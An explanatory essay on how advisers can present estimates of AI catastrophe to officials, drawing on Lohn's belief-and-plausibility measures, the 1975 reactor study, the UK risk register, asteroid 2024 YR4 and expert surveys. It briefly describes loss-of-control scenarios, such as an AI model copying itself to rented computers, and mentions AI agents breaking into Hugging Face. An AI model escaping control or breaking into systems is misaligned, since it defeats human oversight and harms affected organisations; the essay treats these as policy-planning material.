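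An adviser who calls the evidence on AI catastrophe "low quality" should explain the term, because a minister could take it to mean that the danger is small. In medicine, it often means that researchers have run only a few small or flawed trials of a treatment, and that better trials could settle the question. There are no such trials for human extinction, so the adviser should say what the estimate rests on, such as arguments, laboratory tests of AI behaviour and forecasters' judgement.

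### Belief and plausibility

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes giving officials two numbers that separate what the evidence supports from what it leaves open. Lohn, who works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, explains the idea with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its faces, one with a star and two blank.

| Measure | Chance of rolling a star | Reason |
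|---|---|---|
| Belief | 1/6 | One face definitely has a star |
| Plausibility | 4/6 | Only two faces definitely don't |
| Probability | 1/3 | One of the three faces you have seen has a star |

*Belief* is the strength of the evidence for something. *Plausibility* is one minus the strength of the evidence against it. The gap between them is 3/6 because three faces are hidden. If you had seen every face, belief, plausibility and probability would be equal.

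The probability of 1/3 depends on the assumption that the hidden faces resemble the visible ones. Someone who thinks each hidden face is equally likely to be starred or blank would expect one and a half more stars, which makes the probability 5/12, or about 42%. Belief and plausibility can be calculated without either assumption.

#### What the gap tells an official

Lohn describes an expert's view with three numbers that add up to 100%: certainty that a catastrophe will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. Two experts can then give the same probability for very different reasons:

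| | Certain it will happen (belief) | Certain it won't | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| Second expert | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25% |

Suppose two experts each put the probability of AI catastrophe at 25%. The first claims to know everything relevant and regards the outcome as a matter of luck. The second has hardly any evidence either way. An official who hears only "25%" from both would miss that research could completely change the second expert's estimate but not the first's.

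The numbers can also help identify where people disagree. Lohn shows that one group could put the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25% even though both have a belief of only 0.05%. The groups would agree on the case for expecting a catastrophe but disagree about how strong the case against it is, so debating frightening scenarios would waste their time.

#### The difficulty of acting on it

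A ticket that pays $6 if the die shows a star is worth $1 if you go by belief and $4 if you go by plausibility. At a price of $3, you would buy it only if you went by plausibility.

An official who always acted on the belief value would ignore almost every new danger, because new dangers have little evidence behind them. One who always acted on the plausibility value would pay to prevent anything that nobody had ruled out. Choosing a value in between means choosing a probability after all. The gap between belief and plausibility does indicate that it might be worth gathering more evidence before deciding, if the decision can wait.

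Combining several experts' estimates is even harder. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% confident that a catastrophe will happen. If both assign the rest of their belief to "don't know", their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32%. If they assign the rest to "no catastrophe", it is about 4% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn calls these conflicting results an important shortcoming, and acknowledges that experts may be worse at giving these numbers than at giving probabilities, which they have practised more.

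Lohn's brief doesn't test whether officials understand the two measures. Because "plausibility" is also an everyday word, a newspaper could easily turn the second expert's view into "AI catastrophe 99.7% plausible". Lohn's simplest recommendation is that officials keep asking for the probability, then ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This avoids the problem because an expert can answer the last two questions in words.

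### Familiar risks and the Reactor Safety Study

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published an estimate of a risk with almost no history. About 50 commercial reactors of the relevant type were operating, and none had released a significant amount of radioactivity in an accident. The executive summary of the NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) explained the result by comparing it with familiar dangers:

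| Cause of death | Individual chance per year |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles | 1 in 4,000 |
| Air travel | 1 in 100,000 |
| Lightning | 1 in 2 million |
| Accidents at 100 nuclear reactors | 1 in 5 billion |

A graph showed 100 reactors as about as likely as meteors to cause mass death. According to the notes under the graph, the reactor probabilities could be five times too high or too low. The graph counted only people who died soon after an accident, according to a footnote, so it left out later deaths from cancer.

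After a congressman complained about the summary, the commission asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. The group praised the study's methods but said the summary described the study's contents poorly and didn't emphasise the uncertainty enough. It couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but thought the study had greatly understated how wrong they might be. Lewis said the summary had been written as a public statement that reactors were safe.

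In January 1979, the NRC accepted these findings, withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk estimate reliable (NRC, 1979). It still supported making more use of probabilities. Staff could use the study's figures to compare two reactor designs, but not as the main basis for a decision. They also had to mention the wide uncertainty whenever they compared nuclear power with other risks.

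The reviewers hadn't found that reactors were more dangerous than the study claimed. A reply from the power industry, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, argued that the study had most likely exaggerated the risk. Even so, the withdrawal gave opponents of nuclear power "a psychological boost", according to *Nuclear Reactors*, a MacNeil/Lehrer Report television programme broadcast that month. If an agency publishes a very precise reassurance and later admits that it doesn't know, that admission alone can lose it the argument.

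Ten weeks after the withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nobody died, so the accident didn't contradict the 1 in 5 billion figure, but someone who had heard only that figure would have had little reason to expect a meltdown.

An adviser could use the same kind of table to make AI look like a small risk. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median expert gives a 5% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. If such a catastrophe killed exactly a tenth, at random, each person's chance of dying this way would be 0.5% over about 74 years, or 1 in 15,000 a year. That is much lower than the 1 in 4,000 for motor vehicles. The arithmetic is correct, but road deaths happen separately and society carries on, whereas the AI catastrophe would kill over 800 million people within five years. A comparison is less likely to mislead when both risks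 could kill on a similar scale, such as AI and a pandemic, and when the same people estimated both.

### The UK's reasonable worst cases

The UK government's National Risk Register describes dangers such as pandemics, floods and terrorist attacks. For each one, officials write a *reasonable worst-case scenario*, the worst version they consider plausible after setting aside highly unlikely variations. They then rate how likely that scenario is and how much harm it would do.

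A reasonable worst-case scenario gives hospitals and local councils something definite to prepare for. But its likelihood applies only to that scenario, and a milder version of the same danger may be much more likely. Readers can also mistake the scenario for a forecast. In July 2009 the UK government's reasonable worst case for swine flu included up to 65,000 deaths. The number made headlines, and the eventual toll was 457. The planners may have been right to prepare for many more deaths than they expected, but the public could easily conclude that they had been badly wrong.

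Planning for one version of a danger can also leave a country unprepared for another. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), Mengesha, Collins and colleagues note that an influenza pandemic topped the register from 2008 to 2020. Planners did not anticipate a disease like COVID-19, which people could spread without having symptoms. An official review recommended preparing for a wider range of scenarios.

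According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment behind the register excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. AI catastrophe would easily exceed the likelihood threshold if officials accepted published forecasts. The superforecasters on the expert panel put the chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.1%, or about 1 in 4,500 a year if spread evenly over the four and a half years after the survey. The two-year limit is the larger obstacle, since forecasters place most of the risk later.

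Mengesha and colleagues propose planning without a probability estimate. Officials would imagine, for instance, that an unreleased AI model has copied itself to rented computers, then ask who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers it would need to shut the model down. In a pilot, the researchers rated how useful 13 government capabilities would be in scenarios involving loss of control, concentration of power, biology and hacking. The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules they tried.

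The researchers did the rating themselves and treat the results as tentative. A finance minister also couldn't use the method to decide whether to spend the next million pounds on AI or on flood defences. The pilot counts every scenario equally, so the strangest one has as much influence as the most likely.

### An asteroid with a 3% chance of hitting Earth

Astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. They estimated that it was between 40 and 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city. NASA's published probability that it would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1% in late January 2025 and peaked at 3.1% on 18 February. Within a week it had fallen to about 0.004%.

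Better measurements caused both the rise and the collapse. Suppose the asteroid could be in any of 100 equally likely places on that date, and Earth is in one of them, so the chance of impact is 1%. New observations rule out 67 of the other places, and the chance rises to 1 in 33, or about 3%. The next observations rule out Earth's place, and the chance drops to zero. A probability that rises over a run of headlines can therefore be a normal step towards ruling out an impact.

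The drop didn't show that 3% had been a mistake, since an event with a 3% chance usually doesn't happen.

Astronomers had a good way to explain in advance that their estimate would probably change. They rate asteroids on the Torino scale, from 0 to 10, and 2024 YR4 reached level 3. According to the scale's standard description of that level, new observations will most likely move the object to level 0.

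Estimates of AI catastrophe rarely come with such a statement, which would be harder to write. Astronomers share a tested theory of orbits and know when their telescopes will next see an object. No observation of AI could reduce an estimate of AI catastrophe from 3% to nearly zero in a week. Astronomers also had time to wait, because the possible impact was almost eight years away. If decision-makers wait for better evidence about AI, they let companies build more powerful systems while they wait.

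### The International AI Safety Report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes expert disagreement instead of putting a probability on AI catastrophe. It reports that expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI "varies greatly". Some experts consider it implausible, while others think it is likely enough to deserve attention because the outcome could be so severe. Governments asked for the report after a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, some of them nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

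They use numbers elsewhere, for example when reporting a pilot study on whether AI progress could speed up so much that six years of advances happen in two. The median AI forecasting expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. They describe four scenarios for the period to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They call all four plausible and don't say which is most likely.

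Instead of giving a probability for loss of control, a report can explain what loss of control would require. An AI system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and access to systems where it could do harm. The report can then list what researchers don't know in a section on evidence gaps. For an official deciding what to regulate, the list of conditions is much more useful than a bare 5%, because each condition suggests a different kind of rule.

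The omission also works against the report's stated purpose of helping institutions act in proportion to the severity and likelihood of each risk, which is hard to do with no idea of the likelihood. "Some experts" could mean one in a hundred or half the profession, and surveys give at least a rough idea of which. The contributors, who include Arvind Narayanan, might not have agreed on any number, but the report could have described what published surveys found and how far the answers differed.

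A description of the evidence also goes out of date. The report says that AI systems regularly fail at long tasks, but it came out five months before AI agents broke into Hugging Face. An adviser who quotes it should give its date.

### A headline and a briefing

IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports the study of 272 experts and gives the study's low threshold for catastrophe in the article but not in the headline.

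The expert panel's result from May and June 2026 would make a fairly accurate headline:

> **Experts see 5% chance of AI killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100**

A minister's briefing could present the same result like this:

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers how likely AI is to directly cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 5% by 2100 and 0.3% by 2030. A separate group with strong records on short-term forecasts gave 2.4% and 0.1%. The institute's summary gives only medians, so we don't know how far individual experts disagreed, or how many took part (an earlier round had 277 experts). These figures are judgements that can't be checked against past cases, and nobody has shown that they can forecast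 such events accurately. The estimate depends heavily on how fast AI improves. The median expert gave 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, and 2% if it is still only a capable assistant. We should ask for new estimates as it becomes clearer which is happening.

The number of experts comes from LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), an earlier survey of the same panel. A sentence admitting that the spread is missing may look clumsy, but it lets the minister ask for the spread. Without that sentence, medians of 5% and 2.4% could suggest that forecasters nearly agree.

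Experiments support some of the choices in the briefing, while others are a matter of judgement:

| Choice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Numbers instead of words such as "very unlikely" | Experiments, mostly with the public |
| A range beside the median, once the adviser has one | Experiments on trust, using official statistics and COVID-19 figures |
| A statement about the quality of the evidence | Trials with health information; the wording for AI is a judgement |
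| Superforecasters beside experts | Judgement; experiments suggest that conflicting sources can seem less credible |
| Estimates for slow and rapid progress | Judgement, based on the value of knowing what could change a decision |
| No comparison with everyday risks | Judgement, informed by the reactor study |
| No belief or plausibility figures | Judgement, because the panel wasn't asked for them |

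An aide may well cut the briefing to a single sentence before it reaches the minister, so the number and its condition should appear in the same sentence. For example, "The median expert on a 2026 panel gave a 5% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100, or 10% if AI progress is rapid."
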